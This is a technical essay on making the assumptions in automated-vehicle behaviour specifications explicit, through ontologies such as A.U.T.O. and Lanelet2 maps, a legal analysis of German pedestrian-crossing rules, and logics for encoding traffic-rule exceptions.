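The example does not state whether sign_7 applies to lane_3. People read a railway timetable under the closed-world assumption, so if it lists no train at 3:10, they conclude that there is none. OWL uses the open-world assumption, under which a statement that neither appears in the model nor follows from it is unknown, not false.

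The reasoner therefore does not determine whether the limit applies on lane_3. This is correct for a model with no rule about junctions, since the limit ends at the junction in Belgium but continues past it in Austria. To get a definite "no" for Belgium, a developer has to state that a C43 limit does not apply beyond the junction, which is the assumption that the engineer's patch concealed.

The full Belgian rule also has an exception for cases where something else ends the limit before the junction. A developer cannot cover this in SWRL with the condition "if the model contains no end sign", because SWRL cannot test for a missing entry. A missing entry also would not prove that the road has no end sign, so somebody has to record that they looked for one and found none.

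The open-world assumption suits an open context because a vehicle's sensors never report everything around it. Westhofen and colleagues consider a perception system that misses a person in a carnival costume because of their unusual shape. A reasoner can then conclude only that the data contains no road user, not that the road is empty. *Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2024) shows how developers can use this difference in a requirement, with the example of a vehicle that must adapt its speed wherever the absence of pedestrians is not guaranteed.

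The same caution can produce odd results across successive moments. In another of their examples, the data shows a person driving a vehicle at one moment and is empty for the next. In the ontology, drivers are never pedestrians. The reasoner can therefore rule out that the person is a pedestrian at the first moment but not at the second, since they might have got out. If the two moments are a tenth of a second apart, developers will want to add the assumption that people do not leave moving cars.

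### Defaults for a moving vehicle

A moving car has to choose a speed even when the correct answer to a question is "unknown". If it slowed down wherever a pedestrian might conceivably be, it would drive very slowly on every street. Its developers therefore need defaults for what it does when it lacks information.

*One Stack to Rule them All* (Ochs, Doll et al., 2024) describes driving software with several such defaults, which the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe uses in passenger cars and small shuttle buses. The software predicts that pedestrians and objects it cannot classify will keep their present velocity or acceleration. Its guards check each planned path for violations of safety constraints. A guard starts in its triggered state, replacing the planned speed with braking, and releases the vehicle only when it detects no violation.

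The guards default to braking when information is missing, which is cautious. The default prediction of constant velocity is less cautious, because it implies that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will stay there. Uber's software similarly treated objects in the class "other" as stationary. Developers can record such defaults as explicit assumptions.

### Which assumptions each model makes visible

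Vague words often conceal assumptions, and developers must define them when they build an ontology. Westhofen and colleagues built the Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology (A.U.T.O.) in VVM, a German research project on verifying and validating automated vehicles in cities. It consists of 26 files in OWL 2, the current version of the Web Ontology Language. They follow the six layers and add separate modules for subjects such as time, geometry and perception. Developers use it to define "criticality phenomena", factors associated with a higher risk of accidents, such as an occluded pedestrian or a cyclist who wrongly claims right of way on a pedestrian crossing.

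A.U.T.O. defines two objects as "near" each other if they are less than 4 metres apart, and braking as "strong" from 4.61 m/s². In one recorded conflict, a car braked sharply for a pedestrian who appeared from behind parked vehicles. The tool did not report strong braking because the deceleration stayed just below the threshold. An engineer who disagrees with the result can find the threshold and change it.

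Some terms are hard to define exactly. For "misconduct", Westhofen and colleagues formalised only certain cases, such as driving without lights at night, and marked the definition as partial. Readers can therefore see that a recording that matches none of these cases may still contain misconduct.

A map can also make explicit the assumed source of a traffic rule. If a road authority removes a speed-limit sign and the map contains only the number 50, nobody can tell from the map whether the limit depended on that sign or on another one across the road. The open-source map format described in *Lanelet2*, by Poggenhans, Pauls and colleagues, therefore separates observable objects from the lanes and rules that depend on them. A "regulatory element" links the source of a rule, such as a sign or traffic light, to the stretches of lane where the rule applies. According to FZI Forschungszentrum Informatik's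 *Tagging Regulatory Elements*, the software library includes elements for traffic lights, signs, speed limits and right of way, and users can add their own.

Such a link does not record why a sign applies to a particular stretch. A mapper in Flanders has to know that C43 limits end at junctions. If they apply the German rule instead, they will link the sign to too many lanes, and the map will still look well documented. Some lanes have no observable source, because drivers follow an imaginary path through a junction without markings. Poggenhans and colleagues include these paths but advise using as few convention-based elements as possible, because such elements are hard to verify and drivers' habits can change.

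Lippert, Glatzki and Winner (2022), in *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving*, argue that Lanelet2 does not represent legal demands on behaviour uniformly or completely. Their description divides the road network into sections within which these demands stay the same, and gives each section four attributes:

- **Speed:** the maximum or minimum speed, with any conditions such as times of day.
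- **Boundary:** whether the vehicle may cross each edge of the section, and under what conditions.
- **Reservation:** which road users have priority there.
- **Overtaking:** whether the vehicle may overtake.

In the Belgian example, lane_1 and lane_2 could belong to one section and lane_3 to another, because the speed attribute changes at the junction. A lawyer could check these entries without reading any code. The description covers only legal limits, not visibility or road grip, so a vehicle driving at the permitted 70 km/h on ice would comply with every attribute.

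Developers also assume, often without noticing, that certain things will not be on the road. Krzysztof Czarnecki's Operational World Model Ontology (2018), part of the University of Waterloo's *WISE Drive* framework for specifying driving behaviour, lists things that a vehicle may have to respond to. One part covers road structure, and the other covers road users, animals, obstacles and environmental conditions. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) criticises "operational world model" as a vague and unnecessary term that arose because SAE's taxonomy does not relate the ODD to the operational domain.

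Ontologies such as this one are mostly in ordinary language, so an automated reasoner cannot check them, but they can still help people find blind spots. In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) combines the elements of a road ontology with words such as "unsecured", "illegal" and "exploding". For example, combining "exploding" with "manhole" produces a hazard that has been filmed on city streets. He searches public recordings for each candidate hazard and adds any new elements he finds in them. The resulting catalogue contains more than 300 hazardous conditions, illustrated by over a thousand recordings. This shows that the method is productive, but no catalogue can show how many hazards are still missing.

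An ordinary ontology also omits how often things happen, and those frequencies can change the meaning of a test result. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a network that correctly recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 percent. Another reverses the numbers and gets 86 percent. With cats and dogs in the proportion found in Germany, the result is 90.7 percent. The accuracy of a pedestrian detector could depend in the same way on the proportion of day and night images in the test.

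Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to an ontology of the ODD. Developers specify how common each condition is and how conditions depend on one another, for example how temperature varies with the season. Algorithms then complete the description as a Bayesian network, which models these dependencies as probabilities. Testers can use it to draw representative test cases and to calculate how many they need for a given quality target. His detailed example concerns automatic trains, whose surroundings are simpler than a city street. A representative sample would also contain very few rare hazards, such as exploding manholes, so it cannot replace a hazard catalogue. For road vehicles, ika, the automotive institute at RWTH Aachen University, maintains an ontology of ODDs and scenarios that includes measures of exposure.

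| Model | Assumptions that are easy to find | Assumptions that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A.U.T.O. | The meaning of terms, including numerical thresholds | How common a situation is |
| Lanelet2 | Which sign or light is the source of a rule, and for which lanes | The legal reason why it applies to those lanes |
| Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description | The legal limits on each section of road | What speed is safe in fog or on ice |
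| Operational World Model Ontology | What the vehicle may have to respond to | Contradictions between definitions in prose |
| Wiesbrock's probabilistic ontology | How common conditions are and how they depend on one another | Rare hazards that nobody included |

### Use during design and on the road

Salem and colleagues use their ontologies only during design, when a reasoner can run overnight and a person can examine its results. A vehicle in traffic has to finish its reasoning within a fraction of a second, using uncertain data from its own sensors.

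Ontologies have long been used in vehicles. According to Westhofen and colleagues, AnnieWAY, a car in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, used one to interpret intersection layouts. Later researchers reasoned about right of way while driving, but with a reduced ontology and one scene at a time. A.U.T.O. is much larger, and its developers tested it only on drone recordings, whose data they treated as perfectly accurate. They leave real-time use to future work.

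Explicit maps are easier to use on the road because the vehicle mostly looks up results prepared in advance. Ochs and colleagues describe software that uses the lanes in a Lanelet map and their traffic rules to calculate the area where the vehicle may drive. This area can include the neighbouring lane if the rules allow the vehicle to move there. The path planner receives only the edges of the area, so it works in both right-hand and left-hand traffic.

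A team could combine the two approaches by reasoning thoroughly during design and storing the conclusions in the map. It would have to keep the links back to the ontology, or the map would again contain a "50" with no indication of where it came from.

### Reasoning time and modelling effort

Westhofen and colleagues estimate that a busy urban scene contains about 280 individuals. At three scenes per second, a 30-second recording contains 25,200 individuals and more than 600 million possible pairs. Their paper's totals are based on ten times as many individuals, which does not follow from these figures. To keep the task manageable, their tool first analyses each scene separately, then keeps only the individuals it needs for questions about time.

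They tried it on 16 scenarios from four intersections in Aachen, 180 seconds of traffic in total. Even at one scene per second, the amount of data led them to leave out every phenomenon that extends over several scenes. They report that the reasoner needed a lot of time and memory, but give no running times. They also report that many available reasoners are no longer maintained.

The tool found 114,922 instances of criticality phenomena, or 628 per scene. Many were lane markings or other infrastructure hidden from at least one road user, which is normal at a busy intersection. Westhofen and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may not be specific enough. An engineer cannot review that many instances by hand, so someone has to decide which ones matter, and that decision is another assumption to record.

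Faster methods have since appeared. In 2024, Westhofen and colleagues published a tool that answers questions about how a situation develops over time, and showed that the time this takes can grow exponentially in the worst case, even with a fairly simple ontology language. Westhofen's *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering via Rewriting* presents a method that outperforms the previous best, in some cases by orders of magnitude, and identifies a restricted form of question that reasoners can answer efficiently. Both tools analyse recordings after a drive, so these gains are more useful for testing than for driving.

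Writing the definitions also takes work. The VVM team catalogued roughly 300 criticality phenomena in ordinary language and formalised 16 of them for its prototype. Formalising the cyclist on the pedestrian crossing meant agreeing on what the law says, what counts as a cyclist and what riding over a crossing means, then writing a rule with about 20 conditions. VVM Project's *Structuring Operational Domain* recommends that all stakeholders build the ontology together, which should produce better definitions but takes time from lawyers, engineers and testers. Existing ODD standards save only part of this effort. Czarnecki regards them as a useful start, but his method typically needs a far more detailed ontology, which its users refine repeatedly as they consult road-design manuals and watch more recordings. He also finds large language models helpful for suggesting missing elements.

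### Keeping the model current

A model of the road becomes outdated as soon as the road changes, and more detailed models need more frequent updates. *FlexMap Fusion* (2024) lists keeping high-definition maps up to date as one of the main challenges in creating them. The links in Lanelet2 reduce the work because a vehicle that detects a missing sign can identify the rules that depended on it, but they do not show whether the authority abolished those rules or a lorry knocked the sign over.

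Changes in the law can affect many entries at once without any visible change on the road. When Belgium's new road codes take effect, a team with an explicit model can search for every rule that cites the old code. If the junction rule changes, the team has to recalculate which lanes each sign applies to and send the new map to every vehicle. The perception software may also need new training images of the redesigned signs, even where their legal meaning is unchanged.

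## From traffic law to specified behaviour: a pedestrian crossing

The rule that a Belgian speed limit ends at the next junction is definite enough to put almost directly into a model, but much of traffic law is vaguer. Section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, StVO) gives priority at a zebra crossing to people who recognisably want to use it. A human driver can judge this from a pedestrian's glance or step towards the kerb, but developers have to define in advance what counts as recognisable.

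In 2024, Salem and colleagues published the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, a method for getting from the legal text to the manoeuvre by making such decisions in a fixed order and recording them. They demonstrate it on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

### Norm behaviour and target behaviour

The method separates norm behaviour from target behaviour, which ordinary requirements tend to mix. Norm behaviour is what legal, social and ethical norms require of a road user across all scenarios. These demands can be vague and can conflict, because nobody has yet applied them to a particular scene. Target behaviour is what the vehicle should do in one particular scenario, after developers have interpreted the demands and resolved any conflicts between them. Both terms cover what the vehicle must perceive as well as what it visibly does.

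Salem, Haber and colleagues (2022) give the example of a solid lane marking in *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge*, the German paper that first described the method. The norm is that drivers don't cross the marking. If something blocks the car's lane and the next lane is free, developers might specify that the car may cross it, and justify this with the provision on necessity in the German law on regulatory offences. If a court later disagrees, the developers can show which norm they set aside and why, so the court can tell a considered decision from an oversight.

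### Facts and rules

Salem and colleagues took their main building blocks from the Phenomenon-Signal Model, which Hans Nikolaus Beck, then at Bosch, developed with Salem and others in the VVM project. In *Phänomen-Signal-Modell* (2021), Beck, Salem and colleagues asked which signals a vehicle must receive, decode or send to drive safely and lawfully. *Phenomenon-Signal Model* (Beck, Salem and colleagues, 2022) is an English version with a worked example.

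In the model, a vehicle measures properties of its surroundings, such as an object's size, position and movement. Some of these properties serve as indicators, which together establish a fact, much as circumstantial evidence does in court. The vehicle also needs prior knowledge to interpret the measurements. For example, a light turning yellow is a signal only to someone who knows what yellow lights mean. Beck and colleagues took this idea from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Rules then connect facts to actions, in the form "if these facts hold, do this".

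Developers can turn the rules into a graph. They start with the initial positions of the car, the crossing and a cyclist, apply every rule that fits, add the results as new nodes, and repeat until no rule fits. In the example, every path that ends in braking passes through a node where the car detects something, and no path that ends in a collision does. Developers can therefore use the graph to list what the car must be able to detect.

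The model does not explain where its rules come from. One rule in the example, labelled as a rule of the StVO, makes the car stop for a cyclist at the pedestrian crossing. Section 26 of the StVO gives priority to people on foot and wheelchair users, but does not mention people riding bicycles. Stopping for the cyclist may well be wise, but it is the developers' choice rather than a legal duty, and the label obscures this. Salem and colleagues criticise the model for not showing how to derive facts and rules from their sources, and designed their own method to provide that guidance.

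### The steps of the method

1. **Choose and analyse knowledge sources.** These include texts that contain norms, such as a traffic code, and methods for interpreting those texts. Court decisions can serve as both.
2. **Model facts and relations.** One ontology describes what is on and around the road. A second contains the facts that matter for behaviour, the available manoeuvres and the sources that justify them.
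3. **Write rules.** They lead from the contents of a scene to facts, and from facts to manoeuvres.
4. **Check consistency.** A reasoner applies the rules to the modelled scenes and reports contradictions.
5. **Have experts validate the result.** Lawyers, for example, judge whether the inferred manoeuvre complies with the law.

If developers find a problem in the last two steps, they return to an earlier step. They correct a faulty rule in step 3, add a missing concept in step 2, and go back to step 1 if they overlooked or misread a source.

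A grid of twelve zones around the car links the two ontologies. The grid is three zones across and four deep, with one row behind the car and two ahead of it. Developers place signs and people in these zones, and the rules refer to zones instead of distances in metres. Each manoeuvre combines a sideways part, such as keeping the lane, with a lengthways part, such as stopping. The ontologies use OWL, and the rules use SWRL. The road description follows an older five-layer model, which puts signs in layer 2.

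### Reading section 26 as a German lawyer would

For the legal analysis, Salem and colleagues adapted the four steps German lawyers use to write an expert opinion on a case, replacing the case with the scenario.

| Step | Purpose | At the pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Poses the question | Which duties does section 26 impose on the driver in these scenarios? |
| Definition | States the legal conditions | The driver must let people cross who foreseeably intend to use the crossing. Sign 293, the white stripes, marks a crossing, and the blue sign 350 indicates one |
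| Subsumption | Compares the scene with the conditions | Both signs are there. The pedestrian is near the crossing, which is assumed to show an intention to cross. The car is near it too |
| Result | Answers the question | The driver must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary |

Lawyers usually put the premise as a yes-or-no question. Salem and colleagues left it open to find out which facts determine the answer. They report that the definition was the most useful step for conversations between lawyers and engineers. Lawyers need the facts to decide whether a provision applies, and engineers need the same facts to connect the road scene to a manoeuvre.

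Where the English wording has "foreseeably", the German text, reprinted in the Behörde für Inneres und Sport Hamburg's *Hamburger Richtlinien zur Anlage und Ausstattung von Fußgängerüberwegen* (2026), has "erkennbar", which is closer to "recognisably". Foreseeing an intention is a matter of prediction, for which a pedestrian's position at the kerb may be enough, but a recognisable intention has to show in some way. Someone who stands beside the crossing with their back to the road, talking to a friend, might foreseeably cross but shows no recognisable intention of doing so. An engineer who had only the English wording could not notice this difference, which is a good reason for the record to include the original text.

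The law does not define how a pedestrian's intention to cross becomes recognisable, so Salem and colleagues (2022) assumed that standing near the crossing is enough. They called this sensible for their two scenarios but warned that it would probably need another look in a larger project. They suggest looking for a better answer in court decisions, field observations and models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

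The analysis makes other assumptions that are easier to defend. One is that the crossing is in a built-up area. The draft amendment in the Bundesrat's *Zwölfte Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift zur Änderung der Allgemeinen Verwaltungsvorschrift zur Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2025) confirms that authorities may set up pedestrian crossings only in such areas, and only where the speed limit is at most 50 km/h. Another assumption is that duties written for human drivers also apply to an automated vehicle, which German legal scholars still debate.

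Many lawyers doubt that anyone can legitimately turn the law into formal logic. Legislators leave some terms undefined so that courts can adapt them to new cases, and a formula fixes one reading. Salem and colleagues, one of whom is a lawyer, therefore claim only that if the car breaks a rule, their method leads back to assumptions that people can challenge. They don't claim that it guarantees lawful behaviour. Being able to trace these assumptions can matter a good deal to a manufacturer, because type approval in the European Union depends on compliance with local traffic rules, and a court in a product liability case may have to decide whether the vehicle's design was defective.

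### Four rules

Salem and colleagues print four of their rules. In plain words:

1. If sign 293 is in the second zone straight ahead of the car, the fact "sign 293 captured" applies.
2. If the car has captured signs 293 and 350 and is near the crossing, there is a valid pedestrian crossing.
3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car keeps its lane and stops.

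The rules build on one another. The signs and the car's position establish that there is a crossing. Rule 3 is the assumption that a pedestrian standing near the crossing intends to cross, and the car stops because of that intention.

For discussions with lawyers, Salem and colleagues drew this chain as a Causal Behavior Graph, a diagram in which each node is a fact or a manoeuvre and each arrow leads from a fact to what a rule infers from it. The arrows never form a loop, so a reader can start at "stop" and follow them back to the signs and the pedestrian. In their experience, the graphs helped engineers show lawyers what they had specified, and the discussions brought up facts and rules for the ontology. For systems engineers, they used a sequence diagram in SysML, a common modelling language in that field. This diagram doesn't show which fact causes which, but developers can link it to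 the parts of the vehicle that have to carry out the behaviour.

The rules differ from the law in at least two places that Salem and colleagues do not discuss. Rule 2 requires both sign 293 (the stripes) and sign 350 (the blue sign), although the legal analysis treats only sign 293 as obligatory. According to the administrative guideline for section 26, which the federal government amended in April 2025, after the paper appeared, sign 350 is usually unnecessary on approaches where drivers have to give way anyway. Where sign 350 is missing, rule 2 would not apply, so rules 3 and 4 would not apply either, and no rule would require the car to stop for a pedestrian standing at the crossing.

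The other difference concerns speed. Section 26 requires drivers to approach at moderate speed and to wait if necessary. Rule 4 is stricter in that it always requires a stop, but no printed rule makes the car slow down first, and the available manoeuvres do not include a moderate approach. Pedestrians rely on that approach to tell whether a driver has noticed them. According to the Behörde für Inneres und Sport Hamburg, the guideline allows authorities to lower the limit to 30 km/h where drivers regularly fail to slow down enough to show that they will yield.

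A reasoner would not report either difference, because neither is a contradiction. A traffic lawyer who was shown the rules could probably find both in a few minutes.

### The same rules with two pedestrians

In both scenarios, the car enters a T-junction from the left and approaches the crossing. In scenario A, the pedestrian walks directly onto the crossing. In scenario B, the pedestrian crosses the road a little before the crossing, between the car and the markings.

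| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid crossing (rule 2) | Inferred | Inferred |
| Pedestrian near the crossing | Yes | Not inferred |
| Intention to cross (rule 3) | Inferred | Not inferred |
| Manoeuvre | Stop in the zone before the crossing | Keep lane at the desired speed |
| Outcome | The pedestrian can cross | The car hits the pedestrian |

The specification was consistent in both cases and every rule worked as written, but in scenario B the car would still have hit the pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, this is a specification insufficiency, and the pedestrian's position is the triggering condition.

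Salem and colleagues found the problem by comparing the inferred manoeuvre with the one they expected, then traced its cause through the chain of rules. The pedestrian was not "near" the crossing, so the rules inferred no intention to cross and the car did not stop. The link from rule 3 back to the legal analysis shows that this condition is an assumption, not a legal requirement, so developers are free to change it.

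However, the written assumption differed slightly from the one in the model. In the legal analysis, the pedestrian is near the crossing in both scenarios, and the driver must stop in both. In the ontology, "near" depends only on how the developers laid out the zones, and the pedestrian in scenario B stands in a zone that does not count as near. A numerical definition, like the 4 metres in A.U.T.O., would have made the mismatch easier to see.

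Scenario B also depends on a default. None of the four printed rules leads to driving on, and SWRL cannot express "if there is no reason to stop". The list is partial, so another rule may cover this. Either way, the specification lets the car keep its speed unless something triggers a stop, whereas the guards in the FZI's software brake by default. This choice probably matters more for safety than the exact meaning of "near", and it belongs in the record too.

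### The repair and what it costs

Salem and colleagues removed the pedestrian's exact position from the condition, which now requires only that a pedestrian is somewhere in the scene. With this change, the rules infer a stop in both scenarios. The researchers consider the change legally sensible because German courts have in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross without using the markings.

The new drawback is that the car stops for every pedestrian who stands on the pavement close to a crossing. Someone waiting for a bus there could hold the car up until the bus arrives, because the rules describe a single scene and contain no time limit. Hamburg's guidelines give an idea of how often this might happen. They normally require a crossing on safety grounds where at least 300 vehicles and 100 pedestrians an hour meet. That is one pedestrian every 36 seconds on average, not counting people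 who merely walk past. Salem and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose adding the pedestrian's posture to the description of the scene, which would require further facts and rules, and a vehicle that can recognise posture reliably.

The repair may also not prevent the collision. In scenario A the car stops in the zone before the crossing, but in scenario B the pedestrian is walking roughly there. A car that drove through the place where the pedestrian stepped out and then stopped at the edge of the markings would still satisfy the rules. The specification relies on the unwritten assumption that anyone the car has to stop for is on the crossing or beyond it, which was true in scenario A. The change to rule 3 leaves this assumption in place.

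Another repair would have been to start with the sources. Section 26 concerns pedestrian crossings, and scenario B is about somebody who doesn't use one. In the official text of the StVO published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, section 3(2a) requires drivers to behave so that they do not endanger children, older people or people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. This duty applies with or without a crossing. The administrative guideline for section 26 also recommends railings where pedestrians have to make a detour to reach a crossing, presumably because some of them would otherwise cross elsewhere.

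If section 3(2a) had been among the knowledge sources, developers might have specified a slower approach whenever a child is on the pavement and kept the narrower condition for adults who are standing still. That could reduce unnecessary stops. It would also make the car's behaviour depend on telling a child from a short adult, and developers would have to make an assumption about how well it can do that. The method allows developers to return to the first step in this way, but it gives no criterion for deciding whether a failure comes from a bad rule, a missing concept or a missing source. The easiest fix will often be to loosen the rule.

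### A parked car

The record helped in scenario B because it contained the relevant assumption. The 2022 paper by Salem and colleagues uses a different second scenario. The pedestrian walks towards the crossing as before, but a parked car hides the area beside the crossing until the automated vehicle has reached the point where it should stop.

The model contained the vehicle, the pedestrian and the crossing, but no concept of one object hiding another. The developers had built it from the first scenario, in which nothing blocks the view. Listing a pedestrian as present also does not show whether the car can detect them. The rules and recorded assumptions were all correct. The experts noticed the gap by thinking through the scenario, and Salem and colleagues conclude that experts have to review every scenario.

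The omission is a little surprising, because in the Phenomenon-Signal Model, Beck and colleagues, largely the same group, give rules for which zones the car can see from which position. In their example, the car can never notice the cyclist waiting right beside the crossing, and the braking they trace begins only when the cyclist is already on it. The project therefore already had knowledge about visibility that the new model does not include.

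The second scenarios from 2022 and 2024 correspond to the two kinds of hidden assumption that Harel and colleagues distinguish. The 2024 scenario involves a deliberate simplification of the pedestrian's position, while the 2022 scenario involves visibility, which nobody considered when building the model.

### Strength of the evidence

Salem and colleagues began by deriving nine requirements for a behaviour specification from the literature, and then judged their own method against them.

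| Requirement for the specification | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. Derive behaviour from the needs of those affected | Met |
| 2. Adapt to changes in these needs and to technical limits | Not tested |
| 3. Stay consistent across the scenarios considered | Met |
| 4. Refer to a consistent description of the environment | Met |
| 5. Include only information that affects behaviour | Met |
| 6. Help to identify the capabilities the vehicle needs | Not covered |
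| 7. Stay independent of the technical solution | Met |
| 8. Provide criteria for comparing manoeuvres | Qualitative only |
| 9. Support several levels of detail | Tried only at the most abstract level |

The first entry is a generous assessment, because the example covers only one section of one regulation and its guideline. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that a purely legal analysis leaves out other needs. The paper's introduction mentions the differing wishes of passengers and pedestrians, but the analysis doesn't include them, so the example contains no conflict. Resolving conflicts is the main reason for separating norm behaviour from target behaviour, so the example doesn't test the part of the method that developers would find hardest.

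The second entry matters most for the claim that explicit assumptions are easier to update. In scenario B, the people who had just written the specification made the repair by changing it. Nobody has tried to update such a specification years later, with a different team, after a change in the law. The amended guideline on sign 350 would be a good case to try this on.

Scenario B wasn't much of a discovery either. The introduction already asks what the car should do if the pedestrian doesn't use the marked area, so the team knew to check that case. An ordinary simulation without an ontology would also have revealed the collision. The method's own contribution was to trace the collision to the assumption behind it, but with only four printed rules, engineers could have done that with almost any notation. Salem and colleagues argue that two other published approaches would have made the assumption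 harder to find, but they compared the approaches on paper and did not have engineers use them. They had no control group and did not measure time or missed errors.

Such links should be more useful in a larger specification, but they will also take more work to create. Salem and colleagues entered every object in both scenes by hand, and a reasoner cannot detect when somebody has put a pedestrian in the wrong zone. It also lists every conclusion it can draw, including redundant ones that a developer has to sort out. Salem and colleagues hope to generate part of the model automatically from a scenario language that the industry already uses. They correctly point out that other kinds of model-based engineering also take a lot of manual work, but they did not measure the effort, so a manufacturer cannot judge from this comparison whether their method is worth it.

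The papers of 2022 and 2024 seem to be the only published applications of the method, and both come from the same group. Companies may have applied it without publishing the work. A fairly simple experiment could test the method convincingly. Researchers could plant a few dozen faulty assumptions in a specification for several hundred scenarios, then give one team the recorded sources and links and another only the rules and test results. They could then compare how many faults each team finds, how long it takes, and how many new faults its repairs introduce.

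## Encoding traffic rules with exceptions and priorities

The four printed rules for the pedestrian crossing contain no exceptions, but traffic law has many. For example, drivers must not cross a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) considers a car behind a stopped truck on a road with a solid line. A human driver would cross the line to pass the truck, whereas a vehicle that followed the rule strictly would wait until the truck moved.

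An engineer could add a branch to the planner, the program that chooses the car's path, so that it ignores the line once the vehicle ahead has stood still for ten seconds. That would be a processing exception, like the Belgian speed-limit patch. Alternatively, the engineer could state the exception as part of the rule and keep the rule outside the planner, where a lawyer can compare it with its source.

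### Where the exception comes from

In Germany the solid line is sign 295. The written regulation forbids drivers to cross or straddle it, but in 1960 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm held that a driver may cross the line to pass a parked vehicle, or one that has stopped for more than a short time, if this does not endanger other traffic. A developer who encoded only the written regulation would miss this exception.

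The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, eds., 2023) describes how a team of legal experts searched 173 decisions on sign 295 for such unwritten rules. The team found 35 decisions that state a norm and derived 21 rules from them. Some of these rules limit the exception. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists twenty court-made rules, including one that forbids crossing the line to overtake a vehicle waiting to turn left.

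"Stalled" and "caution" therefore contain several assumptions. The values below are only illustrative, since the court in Hamm gave no numbers.

| Word | Question for the developers | Assumption in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled | How long must the vehicle have stood still? | 10 seconds |
| Stalled | Could it be waiting for something? | It is not in a queue, at a red light or about to turn left |
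| Stalled | How does the car know? | Its sensors have tracked the same vehicle for all 10 seconds |
| Stalled | Is there room to pass without crossing the line? | No |
| Caution | How large a gap must remain to oncoming traffic? | 3 seconds after the car is back in its lane |
| Caution | How fast might traffic beyond the car's view approach? | At the speed limit |
| Caution | Who else could be in danger? | Nobody will step out from behind the vehicle |
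| Caution | How long may the car stay across the line? | 12 seconds |

### Metric temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and metric temporal logic adds durations. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used temporal logic for German motorway rules, which they took from the national regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. The solid-line rule could look like this:

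```
G ( start_crossing →
        ∃v ( blocks(v) ∧ H[0,10] still(v) ∧ ¬waiting(v) )
        ∧ clear
        ∧ F[0,12] in_lane )
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment of the drive |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| ∃v | There is a vehicle v for which the following holds |
| ∧, ¬ | And, not |
| H[0,10] | At every moment of the past 10 seconds |
| F[0,12] | At some moment in the next 12 seconds |
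| start_crossing | The car first touches the solid line |
| blocks(v) | Vehicle v leaves no room to pass within the lane |
| still(v), waiting(v) | Vehicle v is stationary; it is waiting in traffic or to turn |
| clear | Passing leaves a 3-second gap to oncoming traffic and endangers nobody else |
| in_lane | The car is entirely within its own lane |

The formula tests the conditions only when the car starts to cross. If it tested them throughout the manoeuvre, the car would break the rule as soon as it drew level with the stalled vehicle, because that vehicle would no longer be blocking its way. But the formula does not cover an oncoming car that appears unexpectedly halfway through.

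Every further exception, such as a police officer waving cars across the line, requires changing the formula. Manas and Paschke make this easier by arranging exceptions as a hierarchy of separate modules in temporal logic. They used this hierarchy to monitor recorded vehicle trajectories.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. In its defeasible form, one rule can override the conclusion of another. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in another paper from the same workshop, used it to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. In their notation, the solid-line rule needs three lines:

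```
r1:                               => [F] cross_line
r2: stalled(v) & safe_to_pass(v)  => [P] cross_line
r2 >> r1
```

The rules are named r1 and r2, v is again a vehicle, and & means "and". The arrow => means "normally leads to". [F] marks an action as forbidden and [P] marks it as permitted. A third operator, [O], would mark it as obligatory. r1 has no condition to the left of its arrow, so the prohibition always applies. The last line gives r2 priority over r1 when both apply.

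The specific rule defeats the general one here because the developers wrote that line. The logic does not determine which rule is more specific. Without the line, the two rules would block each other, and a reasoner would conclude neither that crossing is forbidden nor that it is permitted. Adding the police officer requires one new rule and one new priority, with no changes to r1 or r2.

A reader can check such an encoding against the law line by line. Queensland's rule 141 forbids overtaking on the left, but makes an exception for a stationary vehicle that the driver can safely pass on that side. The published encoding of this exception also requires a marked lane, a condition that belongs to a different exception in the same rule. On a road without marked lanes, a car using this encoding would lack permission to pass a stationary vehicle on the left, even where the law allows it.

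Bhuiyan and colleagues tested their system on 40 overtaking manoeuvres and asked drivers and experts to judge the same ones. Participants agreed with the system about legality 84 percent of the time in clear cases, but only 59 percent of the time in cases close to the system's thresholds. Bhuiyan and colleagues reasonably take the drop as a sign that these cases were borderline, but it also means that many people would dispute where the system draws the line. Agreement with participants does not establish legal correctness, because, as Bhuiyan and colleagues point out, only the courts can interpret the rules with authority.

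### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. They define a rule as a function

r : Ξ → ℝ₊

where Ξ is the set of possible outcomes, each including the movements of everyone on the road, and ℝ₊ is the set of non-negative numbers. The value r(x) measures how badly outcome x violates the rule, and zero means full compliance. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking. The example needs at least three:

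```
δ(x) = seconds by which the gap to oncoming traffic falls short of 3
β(x) = 1 if the car stays behind a stalled vehicle, otherwise 0
λ(x) = seconds for which the car is across the solid line
δ > β > λ
```

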